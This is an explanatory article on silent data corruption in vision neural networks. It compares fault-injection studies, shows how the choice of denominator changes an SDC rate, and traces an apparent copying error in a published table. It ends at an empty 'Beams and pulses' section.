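# Silent data corruption rates in vision networks: what fault-injection studies report and why they differ

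## What is silent data corruption in a vision network, and what does an SDC rate measure?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output that a computer produces without a crash, a warning or any other sign of error. It can begin when a stray particle or a failing transistor changes a single bit from 0 to 1 and the program continues with the altered number. SDC matters for vision networks, the neural networks that recognise objects in images, because cars and robots act on the networks' output.

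Researchers study silent data corruption through fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value in a running system and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. The SDC rate is the share of injected faults that end in silent data corruption. Published rates for vision networks range from well under one percent to about twenty percent.

### From an image to a class or a set of boxes

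A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional neural network, the usual design in this research, passes that grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a much smaller grid called the kernel slides across the image. At each position, the hardware multiplies every number in the kernel by the image number beneath it and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch of image resembles the kernel's pattern, such as an edge. The sums form a new grid, which becomes the input to the next layer.

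A kernel of 3 by 3 numbers on a single grid therefore needs nine multiply-and-accumulate operations (MACs) per position. Each MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and a fault in any of them can affect the result. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures a layer's complexity by its number of MACs. According to *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016), the early image classifier AlexNet performs 724 million MACs for one image, and the later ResNet-50 performs 3.9 billion.

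The numbers in the kernels are called weights. Training sets them, and they stay in memory from one image to the next. AlexNet has 61 million of them. Activations are the values the layers compute for the current image, and the hardware can discard them once the next layer has used them. A flipped bit in a stored weight can affect every image until someone reloads the weights, while a flipped bit in an activation normally affects only one.

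*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) describes the common steps between convolutions. An activation function such as ReLU sets negative values to zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area. Near the end, many networks have fully connected layers, in which every value feeds into every output. A classifier finishes with one score per class (1,000 classes for networks trained on ImageNet), ranks the classes by score, and gives the top class as its answer. If "truck" scores 0.80 and "bird" 0.05, an error that lowers "truck" to 0.70 does not change the answer.

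A detection network outputs a box and a class for each object, so a fault can make it miss a pedestrian or report one who is not there. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, alongside a ResNet, which only classifies.

### How a bit goes wrong

At sea level, about 13 neutrons cross each square centimetre every hour, and very few disturb anything. A neutron that upsets a transistor can flip a bit in memory or cause a current spike in a logic circuit. The spike becomes an error if a storage element captures it. Engineers call these soft errors because they corrupt data but usually leave the device undamaged, so the next value written to the same place is correct.

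Low voltage can cause errors by making transistors switch more slowly. Circuits run to a clock, and each result has to settle before the next tick, so a slower circuit may store a result that has not settled yet. Ageing can also disturb the arithmetic. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the clusters on which ByteDance trains language models. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40 percent appeared around a year after it. The vendor's analysis points to electrical resistance that drifts under sustained heavy use.

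A soft error corrupts a value once, while a permanent fault recurs whenever the computation uses the broken part. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models permanent faults as "stuck-at" faults, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 regardless of the value it should carry. Real defects are often less regular. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) found in Google's data centres that a defective chip keeps producing errors, but not on every run of the same program, because its internal state, voltage, frequency and temperature vary between runs.

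Research on silent corruption long dealt mainly with radiation and artificial faults. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a report from Facebook, described hundreds of processors that repeatably corrupted data because of their own characteristics. Many injection studies of vision networks, however, assume soft errors. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020), for example, assumes at most one fault per run of the network because soft errors are rare relative to the time a network takes to process one image.

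### Masked, detected or silent

Suppose an activation holds the number 2, stored as a plain binary integer. If its lowest bit flips, the value becomes 3, and if the bit worth 1,024 flips instead, the value becomes 1,026. A flip can have different effects in other number formats. The consequences of the changed value depend on where it goes next.

A fault is often masked, meaning that it leaves the output unchanged by whatever criterion the study applies. This can happen in many ways in a convolutional network. The program may never read the corrupted value, or pooling may drop it in favour of a larger neighbour. If the flip turns −3 into −1,027, ReLU replaces either number with zero. A small weight in a later layer may shrink the error until it no longer affects the ranking of the classes. In a version of AlexNet with 16-bit numbers, Li and colleagues found that pooling and ReLU masked about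 84 percent of the faults before they reached the last layer. Of the faults that did reach it, only about 5.5 percent on average changed the ranking.

A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is an error that is noticed but can't be corrected. The program crashes or hangs, or a hardware check raises an alarm. Some memory can detect a flipped bit but not correct it, and it raises the alarm whether or not the bit would have affected the result. Lecture slides from MIT (2022) call the alarm a "false DUE" when the bit would not have mattered. In unprotected memory the same fault would have been masked, so adding detection can turn masked faults, as well as silent corruptions, into DUEs. Memory with full error correction repairs the bit, and the program continues with the right value.

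A corrupted calculation can produce the special value "not a number", and a program can detect the fault by checking for that value. Tung and colleagues, however, count a fault as detected only when the processor itself raises an exception, so they classify such outputs as silent corruption. The choice hardly matters in their simulations, because invalid and infinite values made up about 1 percent of the corrupted values.

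The 1,026 survives pooling because it is now the largest value in its neighbourhood. The next convolution multiplies it by weights and adds the results to many sums, so a wrong class may get the top score. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a truck as a bird after a soft error, so that a self-driving car might not brake. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, one fault changed a steering network's output from 156.58 degrees to −46.47 degrees. Both errors are silent because the program neither stops nor reports a problem.

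An output is "wrong" here if it differs from the output of the fault-free run on the same image. Vision networks also misclassify images on healthy hardware, and those mistakes are not silent data corruption. Studies use different criteria for how much the output must change before it counts as corruption.

### The SDC rate and its denominator

The definition is a simple fraction:

SDC rate = silent corruptions ÷ faults injected

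Suppose a campaign injects one fault into each of 3,000 runs. If 2,700 faults are masked, 30 lead to a detected error and 270 corrupt the output silently, the SDC rate is 270 ÷ 3,000, or 9 percent.

The numerator gets most of the attention, but the denominator can move the figure just as easily. Some researchers leave out detected errors, since a crash is not silent. Others leave out faults in values that the program never reads, since those faults could not have done anything. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,700 masked faults were of this unread kind. The same 270 corruptions then support four different rates:

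| Faults in the denominator | Calculation | SDC rate |
|---|---|---|
| All injected faults | 270 ÷ 3,000 | 9.0% |
| All except detected errors | 270 ÷ 2,970 | 9.1% |
| Only faults in values the program read | 270 ÷ 1,800 | 15.0% |
| Values the program read, without detected errors | 270 ÷ 1,770 | 15.3% |

Leaving out detected errors makes little difference here because there are only 30 of them. If there were 900, with the same 270 silent errors, leaving them out would raise the rate from 9 percent to 12.9 percent. That proportion is plausible for faults deep in a processor, where Tung and colleagues recorded about 28,000 hangs and detected errors compared with 25,000 silent corruptions.

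These exclusions are common practice. Li and colleagues define their SDC probability over activated faults only, those that reach some state visible to the program. Chen and colleagues' SDC rate corresponds to the last row of the table, because they consider only activated faults and leave out those that would crash the program. However, they describe it as the percentage of transient faults that cause SDCs, which sounds like the first row. Tung and colleagues remove fault locations that their test programs cannot reach before injection, which cut the candidates for one representative program from 6,925 to 1,507. If none of the discarded locations could have caused a corruption, a rate over the remaining 1,507 is about 4.6 times as high as a rate over all 6,925.

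Each of these denominators is valid. A rate over activated faults describes how well the network absorbs errors, while a rate over all faults also reflects how much of the hardware is idle or holds unneeded data. The two kinds of rate can be compared only if the activated share is known. Multiplying the rate over activated faults by that share gives the rate over all faults. In the example, 60 percent of the faults were in values the program read, so a rate of 15 percent over activated faults equals 9 percent over all faults.

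A study can make the same exclusion implicitly through its choice of where to inject faults. Chen and colleagues flip a bit directly in the output of one of the network's operations, which the next operation will normally use. A particle can instead hit a register that holds no data the network needs.

### Three quantities that share the name "rate"

The SDC rate from fault injection is the probability of silent data corruption given that a fault has occurred. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues point out that fault-injection experiments start from an assumed fault and trace its effects. The resulting rate has no unit of time, so it could be 9 percent whether faults occur once a day or once a century.

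Safety standards instead use failures per hour, usually in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. Converting an SDC rate to FIT also requires knowing how often faults strike the hardware. Reports from data centres sometimes give an hourly figure directly. Mitra and colleagues tested processors they already knew to be defective and found a median of 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days for each chip. This figure applies only to defective chips, not to the average processor, and it does not give the probability that a particular fault corrupts an output.

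The third quantity is the share of machines with defective chips. Mitra and colleagues estimate that around 1,000 chips per million in Google's fleet can cause silent corruption, with values from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. Meta (2025) likewise reports about one fault per thousand devices. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, the computer scientist Dimitris Gizopoulos stresses that this widely quoted "one in a thousand" counts chips with a defect that can produce silent corruption. How often such a chip silently corrupts data depends on the programs it runs, how often they use the defective unit, and whether the defect is active at that moment.

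That last dependence can be extreme. Zheng and colleagues replayed on each defective GPU the workload that had first raised suspicion, and recorded the share of replays that gave a wrong result. This share, which they also call an "SDC occurrence rate", ranged from 100 percent down to a millionth of one percent. It is measured over runs on a chip already known to be faulty, so it does not measure the share of injected faults that corrupt an output. Below, "SDC rate" always means the latter, the probability of silent corruption once a fault has occurred.

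## How high are the reported rates, and where does the figure of about twenty percent come from?

The figure of about twenty percent comes from experiments that Chen and colleagues ran to test Ranger, their method of capping a network's internal values so that a bit flip does less harm. Without Ranger, between 19.6 and 19.9 percent of single bit flips changed the predicted class in four of their six image classifiers.

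Other researchers have flipped single bits in similar networks and found rates below one percent. One published table lists 0.32 percent, about sixty times lower than a Ranger result for what looks like the same network, images and number format. That gap appears to come from a copying error. Most of the other low figures are real results from different experiments.

### The Ranger baseline

Of the six classifiers, LeNet is a small network that reads handwritten digits, VGG11 recognises German traffic signs, and AlexNet classifies the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other three, VGG16, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, classify ImageNet photographs. Chen and colleagues also tested two networks that output a steering angle, and found rates of 16 to 28 percent, depending on how large an error the researchers counted.

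For each network they chose ten images that it classified correctly on fault-free hardware. In each run they picked a random value from the outputs of the network's operations, such as a convolution or a pooling step, flipped one random bit in it, and let the network finish. If the class changed, they counted a silent corruption. They made 5,000 injections per network, or 3,000 for the slower ImageNet networks. Ten images are a small sample of any of these datasets, so the rates are a better measure of how flips affect those images than of how the effect varies from image to image.

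The flips came from TensorFI, a tool for networks written in Google's TensorFlow software. As Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) explain in *TensorFI*, the tool builds a copy of the network's operations. The copy works like the original, except that the chosen operation returns a corrupted output.

Injecting faults at that point suits the kind of hardware faults covered in the Ranger study. Chen and colleagues consider only faults in the processor's arithmetic units and in the pipeline registers, which hold values between the steps of a calculation. They assume that error correction or parity checks protect the memory, so they never flip a bit in a stored weight.

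They stored each number in 32-bit fixed point, a format with a set number of bits before and after the binary point. They do not state how many bits they used for each part.

They also left out the last fully connected layer. Its values lead directly to the class scores, so capping them provides little protection. The omission hardly affects the unprotected rate. In VGG16, that layer contains 0.0047 percent of the possible fault locations, so even if every flip there changed the class, the rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points.

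| Network | Images | 32-bit, unprotected | 32-bit, with Ranger | 16-bit, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 19.65% | 0.00% | 23.22% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 19.82% | 0.20% | 21.98% |
| VGG11 | Traffic signs | 19.89% | 1.46% | 16.90% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 19.67% | 1.04% | 14.57%* |
| SqueezeNet | ImageNet | 12.83% | 0.27% | 0.37%* |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 6.87% | 0.00% | 1.75%* |

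*Average of the strict and the looser criterion described below.

Chen and colleagues report an average rate of 14.92 percent for unprotected networks using 32-bit values. That average includes each ImageNet network twice, once with the rate in the table, which counts any change in the top class, and once with a rate that counts a flip only if the correct class drops out of the network's top five. The top-five rates are slightly lower, at 18.40 percent for ResNet-18, 11.02 for SqueezeNet and 6.13 for VGG16. Without them, the average is 16.5 percent.

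Neither average describes a typical network very well, because four of the six networks have rates close to 20 percent and VGG16's is about a third of that. The rates are more helpful when converted to bits. If each of the 32 bits in a value is equally likely to flip, a rate of 19.8 percent means that about six bits in an average value can change the network's answer if flipped.

### What capping the values removed

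Ranger is based on the idea that harmful bit flips produce values far larger than any the network normally computes. Chen and colleagues ran about a fifth of the training images through each network and recorded the range of values after every activation function. In the protected network, Ranger sets any value outside the recorded range to the nearest limit.

Their worked example uses the same flip as before, from 2 to 1,026. Suppose that values leaving one ReLU normally never exceed 10 and values leaving the next never exceed 1,000, with a pooling step and then a convolution between them. The flip occurs in the pooling step's output. If only the ReLU outputs have caps, the 1,026 passes through the convolution and the second ReLU's cap reduces it to 1,000, still far too large. Ranger therefore applies the first ReLU's limit of 10 to the pooling step as well. This is safe because pooling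 picks or averages existing values and can't produce a larger one. The 1,026 becomes 10, and the network can usually tolerate an error of that size.

With the caps in place, the average rate fell from 14.92 to 0.44 percent. LeNet and VGG16 showed no corruption in the injections made.

Chen and colleagues also compared Ranger with an earlier proposal to replace ReLU with tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. In LeNet, AlexNet and VGG11, the replacement removed 18 to 38 percent of the corruptions, whereas Ranger removed 93 to 100 percent. Tanh limits the values that pass through it, but a fault can occur in a later operation before the next tanh, as in the pooling example.

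Capping removed about 97 percent of the corruptions that make up the twenty percent rate. A cap has no effect on a flip that keeps every value within its normal range, so nearly all the harmful flips must have pushed some value beyond anything in the fault-free runs. The unprotected rate therefore depends heavily on how large a value a single flip can create, which depends on the number format.

Capping did not lower the accuracy of any of the networks on fault-free hardware, and it added about half a percent to the number of arithmetic operations. According to Chen and colleagues, Ranger has become part of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained networks. The twenty percent figure applies to networks that run without such protection.

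### The same networks in 16 bits

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16-bit fixed point, with 14 bits for the whole-number part and 2 for the fraction. The silent data corruption rate rose from 19.7 to 23.2 percent for LeNet and from 19.8 to 22.0 percent for AlexNet. It fell from 11.9 to 0.37 percent for SqueezeNet, measured in both formats by the average of the two criteria, and from 6.5 to 1.75 percent for VGG16.

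LeNet's rate rose from 19.65 percent with 32-bit values to 23.2 percent with 16-bit values, although the average number of harmful bits per value fell from 6.3 to 3.7. A harmful bit is one whose flip could change the class. Harmful bits fell by a smaller proportion than total bits, so a random flip was more likely to hit one. In SqueezeNet, the average fell from 3.8 harmful bits per value to 0.06, so at most about one value in seventeen still had any.

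The Ranger study does not explain this split. The size of the values that each network computes may partly explain it. *TreeFI* (2026) flipped a fixed bit position in one layer of a small ResNet and compared the effect across different original values. The flip had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some values and caused a sharp drop for others. Two networks whose values lie in different ranges could therefore respond differently to the same change of format.

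Whatever the cause, SqueezeNet's rate differed by a factor of about thirty between two runs of the same study, with the same researchers, tool and kind of fault, so "about twenty percent" can't be a general property of vision networks.

### A table with much lower rates

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), Li, Hari and colleagues revisit their 2017 fault-injection study. A table gives the probability that a low-level error reaches the network's output in several groups of experiments. The numerical entries range from 0.00092 to 0.0162, or about 0.1 to 1.6 percent. Li and colleagues note that the experiments did not all use the same fault model or number format, but conclude that convolutional networks are "naturally highly resilient".

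One row gives a probability of 0.0032, or 0.32 percent, for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 in 32-bit fixed point, with faults in neuron outputs. The Ranger study found 19.82 percent for the same network and dataset, also in 32-bit fixed point and with flips in computed values.

The row at issue in the 2025 table matches the Ranger result in dataset, format and place of injection, as well as in the network's name. The name alone would not make the two results comparable, because the table has rows for both the original AlexNet for ImageNet and the CIFAR-10 version used in the Ranger study. The original is far larger than the CIFAR-10 version, which needs only about 11 million arithmetic operations per image, so a rate for one is a poor guide to the rate for the other. Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman worked on both the 2025 table and Ranger.

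The source listed for the row is an earlier paper from the same group, so the next step is to compare the entry with that paper.

### What BinFI measured

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, set out to find every "critical" bit in a network, meaning every bit whose flip would corrupt the output. For AlexNet, they obtained a reference result by flipping each bit in turn, which took more than a million flips. They calculated that doing the same for one VGG16 operation on one image would take more than 276,525 hours, so they tested only the first 100 values of each operation they chose.

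BinFI, the faster method they propose, relies on most operations in these networks being roughly monotonic, meaning that a larger input error produces an output error at least as large as a smaller input error would. The method starts by flipping a bit in the middle of a value. If the output stays correct, the less significant bits should also be harmless, and the search moves to the more significant half. If the output changes, the more significant bits should also be critical, and the search moves to the less significant half. It finds the boundary between harmless and critical bits in a few steps. BinFI searches the 0 bits and the 1 bits separately because flipping a 0 to a 1 and flipping a 1 to a 0 change the value in opposite directions.

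BinFI needed about a fifth as many injections as flipping every bit, and it found 99.56 percent of the critical bits on average. The reduction is larger for numbers with more bits. In a test on VGG11, going from 16 to 64 bits roughly quadrupled the number of injections for the exhaustive method but increased it by only about half for BinFI.

The researchers used 32-bit fixed-point numbers with 1 sign bit, 21 bits for the whole-number part and 10 for the fraction. As in the Ranger study, they used ten inputs per network and checked that each gave a correct output when no fault was injected.

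The exhaustive BinFI experiments found high rates. In VGG11, 808,999 of 4,483,840 bits were critical, or 18.04 percent. In VGG16, 16,919 of 186,000 were critical, or 9.10 percent. The Ranger study later found 19.89 and 6.87 percent for networks of the same names. The differences are unsurprising because the BinFI experiments covered only one operation of each type in both networks. For the two steering networks, between 27 and 53 percent of the bits were critical, depending on how large a steering error had to be to count.

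These figures are far from the 0.1 and 1.04 percent that the 2025 table attributes to BinFI for VGG11 and VGG16, so the discrepancy is not limited to AlexNet.

### Where the 0.0032 seems to come from

In the BinFI paper, Chen and colleagues also tested whether random flips could estimate a network's overall rate as well as their own method could. They gave random injection the same number of trials as BinFI and reported how far the resulting rate was from the exhaustive result. For AlexNet the deviation was 0.319 percent, or about 0.0032 as a fraction.

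The other entries match in the same way:

| Network | "Probability" in the 2025 table | Deviation of random injection in BinFI | Rate from flipping every bit in BinFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0032 | 0.319% | Not printed |
| VGG16 | 0.0104 | 1.039% | 9.10% |
| VGG11 | 0.001 | 0.101% | 18.04% |
| Dave (steering error over 60°) | 0.0012 | 0.116% | 40.91% |
| Comma.ai (steering error over 30°) | 0.00092 | 0.092% | 32.90% |

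All five figures that the 2025 table takes from BinFI match the same column of deviations, so the table seems to report the error of an estimate as the SDC rate. The numbers are small because random injection estimates the rate accurately, and they don't measure how well the networks resist faults.

This explanation is an inference from the match, because Li and colleagues name the paper as their source but don't say which column they used. The steering rows also match at two different thresholds, which is an odd choice. Still, all five rows are very unlikely to match by coincidence, and the printed BinFI rates for VGG11 and VGG16 directly contradict the table.

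For AlexNet, where the BinFI paper prints no rate, the margins of error give an independent check. If a rate p comes from n random injections, its 95 percent margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With the 217,562 trials used for random injection on AlexNet, a true rate of 0.32 percent would give a margin of error of about ±0.02 percentage points. The printed margins of ±0.15 to ±0.18 points correspond to rates between roughly 15 and 24 percent. The Ranger study's rate of 19.82 percent would give ±0.17 points. So the two experiments probably agree, and the sixtyfold gap arose when the figures were copied into the later table.

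### The low rates that remain

Without the five BinFI rows, the numerical entries in the 2025 table range from 0.15 to 1.62 percent. Only experiments that use other formats or inject faults in other places still support the conclusion that these networks tolerate most faults.

Li and colleagues obtained their own entries by flipping bits in the storage elements of a simulated accelerator, a chip built for neural networks. They used floating point, in which part of each number sets its scale. For the ImageNet version of AlexNet, the probability of silent data corruption is 0.38 percent in 32 bits and 0.32 percent in 16 bits. For NiN, another ImageNet classifier, it is 1.62 percent in 32 bits, the highest remaining entry, and 0.28 percent in 16 bits.

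The remaining numerical rows come from Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *PyTorchFI* (2020), whose experiment is closer to the Ranger study. They also flipped one random bit in one computed value per run, used only images the network had classified correctly, and counted every change in the top class. However, their six ImageNet networks stored these values as 8-bit integers. A little under 1 percent of more than 107 million injections changed the class. According to the 2025 table, the rates for individual networks ranged from 0.15 percent for VGG19 to 0.8 percent for AlexNet.

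SqueezeNet allows the most direct comparison because both teams tested it on ImageNet. Mahmoud and colleagues report a rate of 0.35 percent with 8-bit integers. The Ranger study reports 0.37 percent with 16-bit fixed point and 12.83 percent with 32-bit fixed point. Different researchers obtained the two low rates with different tools, so a flaw in one tool is unlikely to explain them. It is less clear whether the number of bits alone explains the 12.83 percent rate, since LeNet and AlexNet still had rates above 20 percent with 16 bits in the Ranger study.

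The low rates could still understate the danger from real hardware. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed the detector YOLOv3 to a neutron beam and measured a misdetection rate 8.66 times the rate from single-bit flips.

The evidence for the high rates is narrower than the number of reported results suggests, because BinFI and Ranger share three researchers, the TensorFI tool and a 32-bit fixed-point format. BinFI's reference result came from flipping every bit in the tested values, so an unlucky sample of bits cannot explain its high rate. But an unusual feature of the tool or the format would affect both studies. Outside this group's fixed-point experiments, no entry in the 2025 table exceeds 1.62 percent. A test of VGG11 or AlexNet by another group, using a different tool but the same 32-bit format, would show whether the figure of about twenty percent comes from the format or from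 how these researchers injected the faults.

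## How are the bit flips injected?

Researchers can inject a bit flip into a number inside a Python program, into a simulated circuit or into a working chip. The choice determines which hardware faults an experiment can cover, how many runs researchers can practically do, and the denominator of the resulting rate.

| Method | What the researchers corrupt | What they divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | A weight or a layer's output | Flips in those numbers |
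| Accelerator simulator | A variable that stands for part of a chip | Flips in the simulated parts |
| GPU instructions | The result of a machine instruction | Corrupted instructions |
| Model derived from a chip design | Every output that a given storage element feeds | Flips in all storage elements, used or idle |
| Circuit simulation | Any storage element in the design | Flips across the whole circuit and over time |
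| Neutron beam or electromagnetic pulse | The chip itself | Neutrons or pulses |

### One run inside a software framework

The Ranger, BinFI and PyTorchFI experiments all injected faults inside a framework, the software library in which programmers build and run a network. Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, describe an extended version of PyTorchFI called PyTorchALFI. With a tool of this kind, an experiment on activation faults goes as follows:

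1. Run the network on an image without any fault and save the output.
2. Draw a layer at random, then a position in that layer's output (channel, row and column), then a bit.
3. Run the network on the same image again. When the chosen layer finishes, flip the chosen bit in the chosen number.
4. Let the remaining layers finish their work with the altered number.
5. Compare the two outputs and record the fault as masked, detected or silent.
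6. Restore the network and repeat with a new fault.

The third step relies on a "hook", a function that PyTorch calls whenever a given layer has produced its output. The hook changes one number in that output and leaves the rest unchanged. Gräfe and colleagues note that such a flip can represent a fault in the unit that multiplies and adds, or in the register that holds the result before the activation function. It can't represent an error partway through the sum, because the hook runs after the layer has finished adding.

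A weight fault needs no hook because the weight exists before the run starts. The software overwrites it, and the researchers decide how long the wrong value stays. PyTorchALFI can draw a new weight fault for every image, every batch of images or every pass through the dataset. If one faulty weight stays in place for 1,000 images, the experiment produces 1,000 outputs but tests only one fault location. Similarly, PyTorchFI users can apply the same perturbation to every image in a batch or a different one to each, according to *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022).

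PyTorchALFI draws all the faults before the first run and saves them in a file. For 1,000 images, five passes and one fault per image, it draws 5,000 faults. Researchers can then replay the same faults on a second version of the network, for instance one with capped values, so that a difference in the results can't come from a difference in the faults.

### How random is a random flip?

When drawing a layer at random, users of PyTorchALFI can give every layer the same chance or weight each layer by its share of all the values in the network. Suppose a network has two layers. The larger holds 90 percent of the values, and 1 percent of the flips there corrupt the output. The smaller holds the other 10 percent, and 20 percent of the flips there corrupt the output. The overall corruption rate would be 10.5 percent with equal chances and 2.9 percent with weighting by size.

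The way TensorFI chooses where to inject a flip may affect the rates of about twenty percent measured with it. In its one-fault mode, it picks a single operation from all those in the network. In the TensorFI paper, Chen and colleagues attribute AlexNet's low rate in their tests to its many additions and multiplications, which tolerate flips well, and its smaller proportion of sensitive operations such as convolutions. That explanation makes most sense if every operation is equally likely to be picked, regardless of how many values it produces.

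In another small network from the same tests, nearly every flip in the operation that picks the top class changed the answer. That operation outputs only one number per image, so choosing a value at random from the whole network would almost never select it. Choosing an operation at random first would select it as often as a convolution with thousands of outputs.

The Ranger study describes its faults only as random across all operations. If every operation had an equal chance of being hit, regardless of size, small, sensitive operations could have raised the study's rates. That can't be the whole explanation, because the exhaustive BinFI test, which didn't choose bits at random, also found a rate of about 18 percent for VGG11.

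The corruption rate also depends on which bits are flipped. Gräfe and colleagues report that 11.8 percent of single weight faults corrupted the output of an unprotected VGG-16, but they flipped only bits in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The exponent takes up 8 bits of a 32-bit number. If flips in the other 24 did no harm, the rate over all bits would be about 3 percent. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues used PyTorchALFI on object detectors and counted only flips in the nine highest bits, the sign and the exponent.

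### What framework-level injection costs

A framework tool runs on ordinary computers and requires no knowledge of the chip, so researchers can use it before the chip exists. TensorFI made networks roughly 20 to 130 times slower because its copy of the network runs in Python instead of the framework's faster built-in code. Still, 10,000 injections usually took three to four hours, and the slowest experiments took less than 16 hours. Tools based on hooks don't need the copy, and Mahmoud and colleagues could run more than 107 million injections with PyTorchFI.

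Some questions take too long to answer even at this level. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, give the example of finding the five most fragile layers in a 153-layer network by testing every combination. There are about 654 million combinations, so at 50 images per second and 1,000 images per combination, the search would take around 420 years.

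Framework-level injection is still common. *TreeFI* (September 2026) flips single bits in 32-bit weights and activations, and presents these flips as a well-defined set for testing a sampling method, not as a realistic picture of hardware. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) uses software flips to decide which layers of a network should run on which of two chips. Both sets of results show how a network responds to a flip, but provide little evidence of how often a particular chip would produce one.

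### Simulated accelerators and GPU instructions

In 2017, Li and colleagues simulated faults closer to the hardware. They built their injector on tiny-CNN, a small neural-network framework, and matched lines of its code to parts of an accelerator. A flip in the variable that holds a partial sum then represents a flip in the storage element that would hold it on the chip. This method can reach numbers inside the multiply-and-accumulate operation that a hook can't. It still covers only the parts they matched to a line of code, so the corruption rate is calculated only over flips in those parts.

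Many networks run on GPUs instead of dedicated accelerators. On a GPU, researchers can alter the machine instructions, the elementary commands that the GPU executes. NVIDIA's tool for this, NVBitFI, lets one instruction compute its result and then flips a bit in the register that receives it. Some older tools require users to recompile the program from its source code, which they may not have, according to the *NVBitFI* paper.

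Instruction-level tools can change any value that an instruction writes, including intermediate results. They can't directly reach the circuits that fetch instructions and distribute the work, because no instruction writes to those. They also don't identify which layer an instruction belongs to. *TensorDynamic* (Jia, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to target layer 4 in batch 2, when the relevant GPU routine runs 50 times per batch. The user has to calculate the call number, 2 × 50 + 4 = 104, and enter it into the tool. A different batch size changes the order of the calls, so the user has to work out the number again.

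The other difficulty is running time. Most of these tools inject one fault per execution of the program, and a single pass through a convolutional network can involve hundreds of GPU routines. Jia and colleagues therefore built a tool that finds the matrix-multiplication instructions while the network runs and corrupts several of them in one execution. Users can restrict it to a layer or a batch. In its fast mode, however, the tool takes the first available threads (parallel strands of a GPU program) of the routines it selects instead of drawing them at random. Results from this mode therefore describe a convenience sample of the instructions, and they aren't single-flip rates because each execution contains several faults.

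### From a chip design to a software fault

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) uses a chip's design to work out how a bit flip in each part would change the network's numbers, then injects those changes in software. The paper applies this method to NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. It models flips in flip-flops, storage elements that each hold one bit between clock ticks.

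A value in an accelerator rarely serves only one calculation. In the version of NVDLA that He and colleagues studied, the chip sends each input to 16 multiply-and-accumulate units at once, so a flip on the way there corrupts 16 outputs. They call the largest number of outputs that a flip can corrupt the "reuse factor" of the flip-flop. For a convolutional layer, NVDLA's flip-flops divide up like this:

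| What the flip-flops hold | Share of all flip-flops | Outputs that one flip can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights on their way into on-chip memory | 7.3% | All that use the value |
| Inputs and weights between that memory and the arithmetic, or inside it | 37.8% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control signals | 5.7% | 1 |
| Global control signals | 11.3% | A large number, or all |

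A single flip in a weight or a layer's output can roughly represent a fault in the 7.3 percent and 37.9 percent groups of flip-flops. Faults in the remaining 55 percent are harder to represent in a framework, because a flip there may corrupt 16 neighbouring outputs but leave other uses of the same value intact, or it may change a setting such as the number of kernels in the layer.

To check their software models, He and colleagues simulated the circuit from its register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies every flip-flop and the logic between them. They injected 60,000 faults, 10,000 for each of six network layers, and ran each simulation until the layer finished or timed out. About 83 percent of the faults left the layer's output unchanged. Of the 10,028 that did not, 8,262 involved flip-flops that carry data, and for all of these the software model produced the same wrong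 outputs as the circuit. For the 138 faults in local control signals, the model corrupted the right output but did not reproduce its value, because it inserts a random number there.

The remaining faults were in global control signals. The software model counts every active one as a failure, which slightly overstates the number of failures. When He and colleagues followed such faults through to the end of the network, about 9.5 percent were harmless.

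Circuit simulation can inject a bit flip anywhere in the design, but a full study would take too long. He et al. estimate that statistically sound failure rates for these networks would require more than 100 million processor hours, or over 11,000 years on one processor. A common compromise is to simulate only the faulty layer as a circuit and run the rest of the network in software. He et al.'s FIdelity method was 40 to 2,200 times faster than that compromise and more than 10,000 times faster than circuit simulation alone, so they could run 46 million injections.

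It also changes the denominator. He and colleagues start from a flip in any flip-flop, including those that are idle, and add up the categories:

probability of failure per flip = sum of (share of flip-flops × probability that they are active × probability of failure if active)

If all the global control signals were active all the time, they alone would contribute 11.3 percentage points to the failure rate. That rate includes runs in which the chip stops responding, so it is not an SDC rate.

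Studies disagree on whether simple software bit flips underestimate or overestimate vulnerability. He et al. found that such flips underestimate NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25, while Jia et al. report that framework tools consistently overestimate the vulnerability of networks on GPUs. Both can be right, because the NVDLA comparison includes control circuits and values that feed many outputs, whereas the GPU comparison covers only the results of matrix instructions.

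### Beams and pulses

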